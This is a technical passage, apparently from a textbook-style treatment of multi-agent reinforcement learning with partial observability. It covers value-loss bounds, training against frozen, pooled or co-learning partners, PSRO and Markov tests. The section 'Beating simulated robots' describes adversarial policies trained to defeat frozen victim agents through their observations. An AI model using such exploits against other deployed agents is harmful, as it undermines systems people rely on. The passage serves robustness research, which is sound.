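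These results apply to a player facing fixed opponents, because any POMDP is also a game in which the other players have no influence. They are about the worst case, and some cases are easy to solve, such as the hidden lamp, which took three lines. But they explain why most of the useful theory bounds the loss from using a simpler summary instead of looking for the exact optimum.

### Bounds for a summary of the past

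Suppose a player compresses the history into a summary z and plans with approximate rewards and transition probabilities for z. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) call the summary an approximate information state if two conditions hold after every possible history and for every action. The predicted reward must be within ε of the true expected reward, and the predicted distribution of the next summary must be within δ of the true one. We can measure the second gap by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities. The value that the player computes is then wrong by at most

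α = (ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

where ρ is half the difference between the largest and smallest values in the approximate model. The formula solves α = ε + γρδ + γα. An error today consists of the error in the reward, the error from weighting future values by slightly wrong probabilities, and tomorrow's error with a discount. A player who follows the policy computed from z loses at most 2α, since the model may overrate the chosen action by α and underrate the best one by α.

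Consider the partner who always waits, except once in a thousand meetings at A. Going earns the driver 0.995 at A and 1 at B. A driver who ignores the lamp can plan with a single state and a reward of 0.9975, so ε = 0.0025. There is only one summary, so δ = 0. That gives α = 0.025 and a loss of at most 0.05, out of a total reward of about 9.98. The observation fails the exact test but is still almost good enough.

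The guarantee is much weaker when the two colours differ more. Against the partner who goes one time in four at A and never at B, going earns −0.25 at A and 1 at B, so the best single reward is 0.375 and ε = 0.625. The bound on the loss is 12.5, but the true loss is zero because the one-state model recommends always going, which is the best response. The bound allows for errors that all fall on the same side at every step, whereas here they partly cancel.

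A belief state is an exact summary, but the player must know the probabilities to update it. This is an example of Garrido-Merchán's warning that a reduction that works for planning with a known model may not be usable for learning. A window of the last few readings and moves needs no model, and it works as an approximate summary if old information loses its relevance. The usual form of this condition is filter stability, which means that if two players start with different beliefs but then make the same moves and see the same readings, their beliefs converge at a steady rate.

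Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, derive such a rate from two assumptions. Every hidden state must be reachable from every other in one step with probability at least a, whatever the player does, and every observation must have probability at least b in every state. With S hidden states and payoffs between −1 and 1, the loss from using a window of m observations is at most

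4(1 − Sab)ᵐ⁻¹ / (1 − γ)²

If a lamp changes colour 30% of the time whatever the drivers do, and readings through the windscreen are right 85% of the time, then S = 2, a = 0.3 and b = 0.15, so each additional reading shrinks the bound by 9%. With γ = 0.9, the bound starts at 400, which is uninformative because no two policies can differ in value by more than 20. It falls below 1 at a window of 65 readings.

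Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs*, give a better bound for this example. Their condition depends on how far apart the next-state distributions from different states can be and how much the observations from different states overlap. For the same lamp, the bound shrinks by 32% per reading and falls below 1 at 15 readings. It is an average over what the player might observe, and it applies once the window has filled. If the lamp changes colour only one time in twenty, this bound grows by 53% per reading, while Jordan and Kamgarpour's still shrinks but needs 398 readings to fall below 1. For problems that don't meet their first condition, Demirci and colleagues give a second bound based on how thoroughly the hidden state mixes.

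The 2026 work mainly reduces the amount of data needed. Jordan and Kamgarpour's algorithm takes random actions, counts how often each window leads to each next window, and solves the resulting MDP. For a fixed window, the number of steps needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the target error, compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier analyses. This matches the known rate for MDPs. But a smaller ε also requires a longer window, and the number of possible windows grows exponentially with length. When the window lengthens to meet the target error, the data required by their guarantee for the lamp that changes three times in ten grows as roughly the 57th power of 1/ε.

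Results in practice look better than the guarantee. In the test problem, called Probe, a player can give up some reward for a fairly reliable look at a hidden state that changes 5% of the time. The best achievable value rose as the window grew from one observation to five, and the learned policies approached it. At γ = 0.9, the guarantee for this problem would fall below 1 only with a window of 2,395 observations.

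The original lamp game satisfies neither set of conditions. The lamp changes deterministically, so a = 0 and old errors need not fade. Yet a driver who remembers one move does as well as any blind driver can. Against the partner who goes forever after the driver's second Go, no window is long enough. Filter stability is sufficient for windows to work, but the two partners show that without it, windows may either work or fail.

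A different kind of bound covers players who cannot see far away. Picture junctions in a road network, each with its own controller. The next queue at a junction depends on its controller's action and on the queues there and at adjoining junctions, and each controller acts on its own queue and earns a reward between 0 and r that depends on that queue and its own action. A change more than κ links away needs at least κ + 1 steps to reach a given junction. It can affect only the rewards from then on, which are worth at most

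γᵏ⁺¹ r / (1 − γ), with k = κ

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, call this exponential decay and use it to justify estimating each agent's action values from its neighbourhood alone. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible action value is 10, and ignoring everything more than 10 links away changes an action's value by at most 3.14. To guarantee an error below 1, the agent has to observe everything within 21 links, which means 43 junctions on a straight road and 925 on a square grid.

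The bound applies to the value of an action under fixed policies. It limits how far a truncated estimate can mislead a controller comparing two actions, but does not directly bound how much a best response loses. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves a version for policies that also use the neighbours' states. It notes that if the system mixes quickly, the influence of distant agents can fall faster than the discount alone implies. This matters for patient players, since at γ = 0.99 the general bound becomes small only after hundreds of links. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) identifies a class of networks where the influence fades even with no discount. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) still uses the general lemma with the constants given here.

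### When seeing more helps and when it hurts

Against fixed players, an extra observation never lowers the optimum, because the player can ignore it and use any policy that was available without it. The same argument applies to players with and without a memory. The observation may still be worth nothing, as in the example of the driver with a memory and a dirty windscreen.

The argument also gives an upper bound on the optimal value of a hard problem. Zhang and Liu, in *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, add an imaginary oracle that tells the player which region of the state space contains the current state. The new problem is easier to solve, and its optimal value cannot be lower than the original's. They then use its solution to construct a policy for a player without the oracle.

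The conclusion can reverse if the other players know what the player can see and act on that knowledge. Suppose a partner first chooses between sharing a lane with the driver and taking a detour, and the detour gives both of them a payoff of 0. If they share, the driver either keeps pace or cuts in, and the payoffs depend on the lamp, which is equally likely to show A or B. The partner does not see the lamp.

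| Driver's action | Lamp at A: driver, partner | Lamp at B: driver, partner |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pace | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Cut in | 2, −3 | −2, −3 |

A driver who cannot see the lamp earns an average of 0 by cutting in and 1 by keeping pace, so the driver keeps pace. The partner can predict this and shares the lane, so both earn 1. A driver who sees the lamp will cut in at A and keep pace at B. If the partner knows that the driver can see the lamp, sharing is worth (−3 + 1)/2 = −1 to the partner, who takes the detour instead. The driver then earns 0, which is 1 less than without seeing the lamp.

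The result for fixed players still holds. Seeing the lamp raises the driver's payoff from 1 to 1.5 if the partner always shares, or if the partner doesn't know the driver can see it. The loss arises because the partner's policy changes along with the driver's information, so the driver faces a different single-agent problem in each situation.

The driver's inability to make a binding promise also matters. If a driver who sees the lamp could commit to a policy before the partner chooses, promising always to keep pace would earn the driver 1, as before. Promising to cut in at A slightly less than half the time would be better. Sharing would then earn the partner slightly more than 0, so the partner would share and the driver would earn almost 1.25. When the others respond only to the policy, extra information again cannot lower the optimum, because the old policies remain available and the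 others respond to them in the same way.

Arora (2026) studies this kind of opponent in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*. The opponent's policy in each episode is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies, so it stops changing once the learner has kept the same policy for m episodes. Arora compares the learner with the best fixed policy, evaluated against the opponent's response to that policy. The more common measure of regret takes the opponent's past behaviour as given. In the lane game, a driver who always cuts in at A would meet a partner who always takes the detour. Every policy earns 0 against that behaviour, so regret is zero by the common measure but at least 1 per episode by Arora's.

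Arora proves that a learner can keep the total shortfall over T episodes to the order of √T, but only if the opponent's response varies smoothly with the learner's policy. The lane partner violates this condition by switching from sharing to the detour as soon as the driver's chance of cutting in at A passes one half. The driver's most profitable promise is right at that threshold, so a small error in estimating it makes the driver lose everything.

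## Training against players that are frozen, sampled from a pool or still learning

So far the driver has computed best responses from the partner's exact probabilities. If the partner is a trained neural network, nobody can list its probabilities in every global state, but anyone with a copy can run it and observe its actions. That is enough for single-agent reinforcement learning, which learns from sampled transitions and rewards.

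### Putting frozen players inside the simulator

A game simulator has a step function that takes everyone's actions and returns each player's new observation and reward. A single-agent algorithm expects a step function that takes one action. A small wrapper program connects the two. On every call it

1. gives each frozen player that player's own latest observation and collects an action,
2. adds the learner's action and calls the game's step function,
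3. saves the frozen players' new observations and memory for the next call, and
4. returns the learner's observation and reward.

The resulting samples follow the averaged probabilities of the induced MDP, although the wrapper never computes an average. The frozen players must randomise inside the wrapper as they would in play. Suppose the partner goes with probability 1/5. A wrapper that always picks the partner's most likely action makes the partner wait every time. The learner then learns to go every time, which has an expected total of 10 in training but earns 0 against the real partner.

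The learner should have information about whatever the frozen players react to. This means giving it the state, and perhaps a clock, a window of recent play or a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The next section covers how to check this choice from data. The wrapper stores the frozen players' memory, so it could also pass that to the learner. This is useful for finding out how badly an opponent with that information could hurt a frozen player, but it makes no sense if the learner has to play without it later.

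The policy can then be trained with any single-agent method, and its average return over fresh episodes gives a lower bound on what a best response earns, since training may have stopped well short of one. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a frozen policy is what a best response earns against it minus the value of the game. Garrido-Merchán works out that Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, is worth −1/18 of a chip per hand to the player who moves first. If a learner in that seat wins 0.05 chips a hand from a frozen opponent, the opponent is exploitable by at least 0.05 + 0.056 = 0.106 chips a hand.

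Computing exact exploitability requires searching the whole game tree, which is infeasible in large games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead trains an approximate best response with search and reinforcement learning. The resulting estimate converged to the exact value in small games, and in large games the method learned to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play algorithm for board games.

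When players' interests are not opposed, researchers often report NashConv, the sum over players of what each could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies fixed. Two lamp readers earn −2 each on average, and each could earn 5 by switching, so their NashConv is 14. If training found only the policy of always waiting, which earns 0, the estimated NashConv would be 4.

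### Beating simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) applied this procedure to two-player games between simulated robots. The victims were networks that other researchers had trained by self-play, against random earlier versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that adjusts a policy in small steps. The adversary could sample the victim's actions but had no access to its weights. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

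In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The trained blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers also tested a "masked" runner, which always saw the blocker in a typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
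|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Trained adversary | 86% | at most 1% |

So the adversary won because of what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or did nothing won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone does not explain the wins. The table is consistent with the earlier result that an extra observation never lowers the optimum against fixed players, because that result assumes the player makes the best use of the observation. This runner's policy was frozen, and it had learned to use its view of the blocker against ordinary opponents.

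The attack was weaker in sumo, where a fall loses the game. When the robots were humanoid, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary pretrained opponents won. It did badly when the robots were four-legged. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary does better when it controls more of the victim's input. It controlled 24 numbers in the humanoids' input and 15 in the four-legged robots', but the two bodies differ in many other ways.

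*Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the adversary's problem as an MDP on the game's states. That is correct for a victim that reacts only to the current state, but the victims in three of the four games were recurrent networks, which have memory. Each robot also saw the positions of its opponent's joints but not their velocities. The adversary therefore faced a POMDP. Its 86% win rate is still a valid lower bound on how often the victim can be beaten, because the adversary won those games even with incomplete inputs. But a win rate of 45% does not show that the third humanoid is safe, since an adversary with better inputs or longer training might have done better.

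Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play ordinary opponents. A runner trained against both the adversary and an ordinary opponent did better, although the ordinary opponent still won 57% of games, up from 48% against the original runner. When the researchers froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original runner, this time by lying down and tripping the runner.

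The recipe needs a change in cooperative games, where an adversary can lower its partner's reward by refusing to do the task. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, and a player learns nothing useful from facing it. They require the adversary to be a best response to at least one possible partner. In their method, the adversary trains only to maximise its own reward. It trains against a "manipulator", which is itself trained to steer the adversary towards policies the victim handles badly. How much the requirement rules out depends on the game. At the crossing, a driver who always goes still meets it, because always going is the best response to a driver who always waits.

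### A fixed model of a human partner

The same wrapper can hold a model that imitates a person. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. They recorded about 16 games between people for each of five kitchens and split the recordings in two. They trained a network on one half to copy human moves, put it inside the environment and trained a partner for it with PPO. A second network, trained on the other half, stood in for a new human at test time.

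Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in human. The agent trained with the human model scored much better with the stand-in, though not as well as an agent trained with the stand-in itself. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people. The agent trained with the human model outscored the self-play agents in most kitchens, and significantly in some.

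Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why cooperation is less forgiving of human mistakes than competition. In the competitive game, the agent assumes the human will choose the option that is worst for it, so it expects 3 points, but it gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes the human will choose the best option and expects 8 points, but both players get only 1 if the human makes a mistake.

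The human model was not quite a stationary policy, because it needed some memory of recent steps to detect when it was stuck. It sometimes repeated a useless action forever, such as walking into the other cook, so the researchers added a rule that made it act at random in those cases. A bigger limit is that a high score with the model is a lower bound on what is achievable with the model, and is little evidence of how well the agent would play with people. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) warns that agents trained against a human model can exploit a test that uses another such model, and evaluates them in games with real people.

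### Training against a pool

An agent that will meet many partners can train against a pool, with the wrapper drawing one frozen partner at the start of each episode. The partner's identity is then a hidden type, so the learner needs memory even if every partner in the pool is stationary. Training also needs a sensible distribution over the pool. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) argue in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* that researchers often neglect this choice, and many draw partners with equal probability. Villin and colleagues instead adjust the probabilities during training to be the worst possible for the current policy, measured by either its return or its regret, which is the shortfall from the best response to each partner. In their experiments, which included a cooking task, this produced the most robust policies, ahead of self-play and equal probabilities.

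Maximising worst-case return and minimising worst-case regret can lead to different policies. In a pool of a lamp reader and an always-waiter, a driver who goes at B, waits at the first A and then knows the type earns 5 against the lamp reader and 9.05 against the always-waiter. No policy earns more than 5 against the lamp reader, so the worst-case return is 5 at best. The lamp-only policy of waiting at A and going at B also earns 5 against the lamp reader, but only 0.5 against the always-waiter, so maximising the worst-case return excludes it. That objective doesn't reward earning more than 5 against the always-waiter, whereas minimising regret does. Waiting at the first A has a regret of 0 against the lamp reader and 0.95 against the always-waiter, while going there has regrets of 3.8 and 0. Going there one time in five gives a regret of 0.76 against each, the smallest worst case available.

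Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary both the partners and the kitchens. They first train a population by self-play across randomly generated kitchens, keeping early, middle and late versions of each agent so that skill levels differ. They then freeze this pool and train a recurrent network with it, again across many kitchens. The network must also predict the next state, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner. The researchers could infer a partner's skill level from the network's internal memory. Removing the prediction task lowered scores with unfamiliar partners.

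They then had 73 people play with this agent and with five earlier ones in two kitchens that it had never trained in. It earned the highest average score, although four of the other agents had trained in those kitchens. The participants also rated it the best at adapting to them.

### Growing the pool by best responses

A pool can grow during training. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, builds one from best responses. Each player keeps a list of policies. PSRO simulates every combination and records the average returns in a payoff table, called the restricted game. A solver then finds a meta-strategy for each player, which is a probability distribution over that player's list, for example from a Nash equilibrium of the table. Next, each player trains a best response to the others' meta-strategies and adds it to the list. The loop stops when no new response earns more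 than the player's meta-strategy.

Suppose both drivers start with a list that contains only "always wait". The best response is "always go". Once both drivers have added it, the restricted game is as follows, with the first driver's total listed before the second's.

| | Second always waits | Second always goes |
|---|---|---|
| First always waits | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
| First always goes | 10, 0 | −40, −40 |

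In this table's symmetric equilibrium, each driver picks "always go" with probability 1/5 before play starts. Always going then earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 on average, the same as always waiting.

The next step is a best response to that meta-strategy, and a recent claim about it needs care. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) note that a policy drawn once and kept is a hidden variable, which makes the problem a POMDP. They then argue that it reduces to an MDP on the game's states if the players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they have seen and done. They rely on Kuhn's theorem, which states that with perfect recall, any random choice among whole policies has an equivalent policy that randomises move by move.

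The theorem is right, but the equivalent policy depends on the player's history. At the crossing, the partner goes with probability 1/5 at the first meeting and then repeats its first move forever, so at the same lamp colour its chance of going is 0.2 at the first meeting and either 0 or 1 afterwards. If the driver replaces this partner with one who goes with probability 1/5 at every meeting, every policy earns 0, so PSRO finds no improvement and stops. Against the real meta-strategy, a driver who waits once and goes from then on if the partner also waited earns 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2.

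Training on real draws does not help a learner that sees only the lamp, since no lamp-only policy earns more than 0 against this mixture. Perfect recall lets a player remember the past, but it does not add the past to the state. Bighashdel and colleagues note in a footnote that this can be fixed by using the complete history as the state. In poker the history is already included, because what a player knows at each decision includes all the betting so far. In a pursuit game, a snapshot of positions and velocities leaves out what happened earlier.

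The paper's main contribution is joint experience best response, a version of PSRO that needs fewer games. Ordinary PSRO solves a separate learning problem for every player in every round. The new version has all players follow their meta-strategies, records one set of games and computes every player's best response from it. Its weakness is that the recorded games may leave out some actions. If both drivers always wait, for example, the games contain no Go, so neither driver can learn what going earns.

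The obvious remedy is to have players explore with probability δ while recording data, but this changes the problem that the learner solves. If both drivers pick a random action with probability δ, the partner goes with probability δ/2 and going earns 1 − 2.5δ on average, so the driver would learn to wait if δ were above 0.4. Bighashdel and colleagues also tried exploring with the best response each player is currently training, which collects the extra data where it matters and gives an early view of what the other players will do next.

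They tested the methods on Leduc poker, a small poker game, with 100 rounds of PSRO and 10,000 games for each best response. Without exploration, joint experience stopped improving at a clearly worse NashConv than ordinary PSRO. Random exploration worked best at δ = 0.1. Exploring with the current best response worked best at δ = 0.5 and came close to ordinary PSRO while using half the games, about one million instead of two million. Computing separate best responses in every tenth round removed the remaining difference. In three games of pursuit and pushing, the version with targeted exploration matched ordinary PSRO, and both beat players that learned side by side. NashConv in these three games is estimated from trained responses, so it could miss gains that require memory.

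The method comes with a theorem for two-player games with opposed interests. If each player finds a response within ε of the best against the exploring opponents, the final result is within ε + 2Rδ of an equilibrium, where R is the range of possible payoffs. At the best setting, δ = 0.5, the bound is ε + R, which guarantees nothing because no player can gain more than R. The proof sketch also treats exploration as mixing whole policies with weight δ, but the method decides at every step whether to explore, so over ten steps with δ = 0.1, a player explores at least once with probability 0.65.

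### When everyone learns at once

When the players learn at the same time, the learner no longer faces fixed opponents. Its transition probabilities and rewards are still averages over the others' actions, but the weights come from the others' current policies, so both change as those policies change. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state, and after each step moves the estimate for the action taken a little towards r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b), where b ranges over the actions in the next state. Its convergence proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, that the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate, and that r and s′ come from the same distributions every time the learner takes a in s. If the others are learning, the last assumption fails, so the equation that the estimates approach changes during training and the proof no longer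 guarantees convergence.

Stored data also becomes outdated as the partner learns. Suppose a driver has stored 100 cases of choosing Go without a collision while its partner waited, and 100 collisions from choosing Go after the partner learned to go. The average payoff for Go is −1.5, which is wrong for both versions of the partner. Garrido-Merchán points out that estimating the value of joint actions during training, a common remedy, fixes this kind of averaging but not the moving target or the outdated data.

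A partner that is still learning can be treated as a fixed policy, as in influence-based abstraction, if the hidden state includes everything the partner has learned so far. But that state is usually far too large to use, and the player being trained must know the partner's learning algorithm.

Two players who learn at the same time can keep cycling even if they compute best responses perfectly, because each response is correct for a policy that the other player then changes. For example, two drivers who always wait each find that always going is worth 10. Both switch, collide at every meeting and get −40 each. Each now finds that waiting is best, so both switch back and the cycle repeats.

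If only one driver switches, the other's best response is to keep waiting, and they are at an equilibrium with payoffs of 10 and 0. They can reach an equilibrium without agreeing to take turns. If each driver who wants to switch does so only with probability 1/2, exactly one switches half the time, so they reach an equilibrium after two rounds on average. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe this kind of inertia as commonly used in cooperative settings. When interests are opposed, however, best responses can cycle even when players move one at a time.

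They study a looser rule, in which a player who is already best responding keeps the same policy and anyone else may switch to any policy. They prove that in every finite one-shot game, some sequence of these switches leads from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose both players show heads. The player who wants a mismatch is losing and switches to playing heads 40% of the time, instead of the best response, which is always tails. Now neither player is best responding, so both may switch to playing heads half the time, which is the equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show how players who know only their own payoffs would find such a sequence, though they can find one by chance through random experimentation.

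Ozdaglar and colleagues attribute early negative results on convergence to the changing environment, citing Tan (1993), whose learners were hunters chasing prey on a grid, and Claus and Boutilier (1998), who studied pairs of learners with a shared payoff. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) compared the algorithms then available. Littman's minimax-Q reaches the equilibrium of a game with opposed interests even if the opponent never settles, provided the opponent keeps trying all of its actions. It can do this because it learns what a player can guarantee whatever the opponent's policy. Nash-Q, an extension to other games, needs a unique equilibrium. It also needs every intermediate game that comes up during learning to meet restrictive conditions, which nobody can check in advance.

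Learners that do settle can still settle on a poor outcome. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two players choose among three actions and share the payoff. They get 10 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. They get −20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 0 for any other mismatch. While the partner is still exploring and tries each action equally often, the three actions average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Both learners therefore move to the third action and get 4 instead of 10.

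Positive results for independent learners all assume something about the game. Ozdaglar and colleagues present learning rules that converge in two-player stochastic games with opposed interests. The players do not need to know that their interests are opposed, and in the most demanding version they see neither the rules nor the opponent's actions. They revise their estimates of a state's value more slowly than their behaviour, so each state looks almost like a fixed one-shot game. Garrido-Merchán lists a second family, potential games, in which a single function gives any player's gain from changing policy while the others keep theirs. In these games, players who each make small improvements to their own policy reach an equilibrium. A single meeting at the crossing is a potential game, which is why drivers who switch one at a time always stop switching eventually.

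For general stochastic games, the guarantees that Garrido-Merchán lists are for reaching correlated or coarse correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria, and they need a shared source of randomness and policies that change over time and depend on the history of play. A correlated equilibrium is the stricter of the two, because no player may gain by deviating from the shared random draw even after seeing their own part of it. A 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell partly explains why Nash equilibria are hard to reach. If players' updates do not depend on each other's payoff functions, no smooth, deterministic rule without memory converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Rules that use randomness and remember the last two rounds can converge in games that have a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises.

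Players can also do badly even when their action frequencies converge to an equilibrium. In fictitious play, which Ozdaglar and colleagues build on, each player assumes that the other is stationary, estimates the other's policy from the frequencies of past actions and best responds to it. Suppose two drivers start by having seen each other wait once. Both go, and collide. Both then wait until the recorded share of Gos falls back to 1/5, and both go again. The frequencies converge to 1/5, which is the equilibrium policy, but the drivers always choose the same action. They collide at about one meeting in five and lose 0.8 per meeting on average, whereas they would lose nothing by always waiting.

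### Players who react to the policy itself

With the frozen, pooled and learning partners above, the driver could work out the odds of the partner's actions from a complete enough record of play. The record doesn't help against a partner who reads the driver's program before play, as in an earlier example. In Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle with the same form, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a second, smaller prize on the table.

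Suppose the driver's program goes with probability p at every meeting, and the partner inspects the program and goes with probability p too, using a separate random draw. This happens without any spying if a manufacturer installs the same software in both cars. The driver earns

p × [(1 − p) − 4p] = p(1 − 5p)

per meeting on average. The best choice is p = 0.1, which earns 0.05 per meeting and 0.5 in total.

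A learner that compares action values cannot stay at p = 0.1, because going earns 0.5 there and waiting earns 0, so it goes more often. Above p = 0.2, going earns less than 0, so it goes less often. The only resting point is p = 0.2, where both actions earn 0. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021. They define Newcomb-like decision processes, in which rewards or transitions may depend directly on the policy, and show that learners based on action values cannot converge to a non-ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if, given how the environment responds to it, no other action looks better than the ones it takes. In this game, p = 0.1 is optimal but not ratifiable.

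Ordinary policy-gradient training, which adjusts p directly, makes the same mistake if it treats the partner as fixed. With the partner's probability held at q, the payoff is p(1 − 5q) and its slope in p is 1 − 5q, which reaches zero at q = p = 0.2. The true slope, which includes the effect of the partner's response, is 1 − 10p and reaches zero at p = 0.1.

Enlarging the state does not help, because two drivers with p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 can have the same history and see the same lamp, yet their partners go with different probabilities. This happens even at the first meeting, when neither driver has any history. Enlarging the state would help if the partner estimated p from the last hundred meetings, because the driver could keep the same record and include it in the state.

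Treating the whole program as a single choice can work. This means running several values of p for many meetings each and keeping the one with the highest average payoff. The search finds p = 0.1 if the partner responds to whichever program is running. If the partner also reads the search procedure and responds to the value of p that the search will end on, the trial runs do not measure what each program would earn.

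## Testing from data whether the player's view is Markov

The exact test for whether an observation is a state requires the partner's probabilities. A driver who has only trained against a copy of the partner does not know them but has a record of observations, actions and payoffs. If the observation is a state, nothing earlier in the record helps to predict the next observation and payoff once the current observation and action are known. The driver can check this from the record.

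### Does the past improve predictions?

Suppose the lamp is hidden from the driver, the partner is the lamp reader, and the driver tosses a fair coin at every meeting to choose between Go and Wait. The driver sees nothing during play, but a log records the moves and payoffs. Over the long run the lamp shows A at one meeting in three, so the average payoff of Go is 2/3 − 4 × 1/3 = −0.67. The average changes when we group the Gos by what came before them.

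| What we know before the driver goes | Average payoff for going |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.67 |
| The driver waited last time | 1 |
| The driver went last time | −2.33 |
| The driver waited, then went | −4 |
| The driver went twice in a row | −0.67 |
| The lamp shows A | −4, whatever happened earlier |
| The lamp shows B | 1, whatever happened earlier |

Against the lamp reader, a wait always leaves the lamp at B, and a Go at B turns it to A. The lamp is at B two times in three, so after a Go it is at A two times in three, and going again gives an average payoff of 1/3 − 4 × 2/3 = −2.33.

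A hundred meetings are enough to detect the difference. They contain about 50 Gos, half of them after a wait, and the gap of 3.33 points is large compared with a standard error of less than half a point.

With richer observations, nobody can sort the record by hand. The usual approach is to train two prediction models, one of which also receives the recent past, and compare their errors on held-out data. In the lamp game, the mean squared error in predicting the payoff of a Go is 5.56 without the past, 2.78 with the last move and 1.39 with the last two, and it halves again with each additional move.

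A clear improvement in prediction is good evidence that the view is not Markov. The lack of one is weaker evidence that it is, since the model may be too crude or the record too short. An improvement also doesn't measure how useful the missing information is to the player. For example, past readings through the dirty windscreen help predict the next one, but they don't help the player choose an action when the partner always waits.

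### A formal test, and how much past to add

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, turn this comparison into a hypothesis test with a known false alarm rate. They train a forward model to predict the next observation from the current observation and action, and a backward model to predict the previous step from the current one. They multiply the two models' errors at each point in the record and average the products. If the current step contains all the relevant information, the errors are unrelated and the average is close to zero.

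For the blind driver, the forward model predicts −0.67 for every Go. Counting a past Go as 1 and a past wait as 0, the backward model predicts 0.5. The product of the two models' errors is 1.67 × (−0.5) = −0.83 after a wait and averages −1.67 × 0.5 = −0.83 after a Go, so the overall average is far from zero. If the driver can see the lamp, the forward model makes no errors, so the average is exactly zero.

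The full test applies many random sine and cosine transforms to the data before comparing errors, so it can detect a change in the spread of outcomes as well as in their mean. It also pairs steps that are further apart and compares the largest average with a threshold found by simulation. Under the Markov assumption, each average has an expected value of zero as long as at least one of the two models is accurate.

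When the test rejects the hypothesis that the current observation is Markov, Shi and colleagues add earlier steps one at a time, retesting after each, and stop at the first window that passes. If no window up to some limit passes, they treat the problem as a POMDP.

They applied the test to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes, divided into one-hour steps. The observation was average blood glucose, food and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. At a 1% threshold, the test rejected windows of one, two and three hours but did not reject four hours, which had a p-value of 0.068. The policy learned from the four-hour window had the highest estimated value of the ten window lengths compared, −52.57 against −90.82 for one hour. The exact length remains uncertain because there were only six patients, the eight-hour window had a similar value of −54.85, and a 10% threshold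 would have rejected four hours too.

This procedure can give the wrong answer for the blind driver. If the driver remembers only moves, no window is long enough, because a run of Gos that fills the window leaves the colour uncertain. But a window of ten moves consists entirely of Gos only once in 1,024 meetings on average, so it would probably pass the test on a record of a few hundred meetings. The driver needs to remember only whether the number of Gos since the last wait is odd, which takes one bit. Telling the driver each payoff would also work, because a payoff of 1 means that the lamp has just turned to A, and any other payoff means that it is now at B.

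Shi and colleagues also ran the test on a one-player version of the tiger problem, where no window of past observations is long enough to make the process Markov. The player listens at the doors, and each reading is right 70% of the time. At a 10% threshold, the test rejected the Markov assumption well over half the time in almost all set-ups. It did so more often with more recordings and less often with longer windows. When they added the tiger's true position to the observation, which makes the process Markov, the test wrongly rejected the assumption at close to the intended 10% rate.

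### Comparing two estimates of value

A player who cares only about reward can look for signs in its value estimates that its observation isn't Markov. One-step temporal-difference learning estimates the value of an action as the reward plus the discounted value of the next observation, so it treats the observation as a state. Monte Carlo estimation avoids that assumption by averaging the discounted total rewards that followed the action. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 blends the two methods. In an MDP, every λ gives the same value estimates. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses the difference between the estimates at two values of λ to measure what the observation leaves out.

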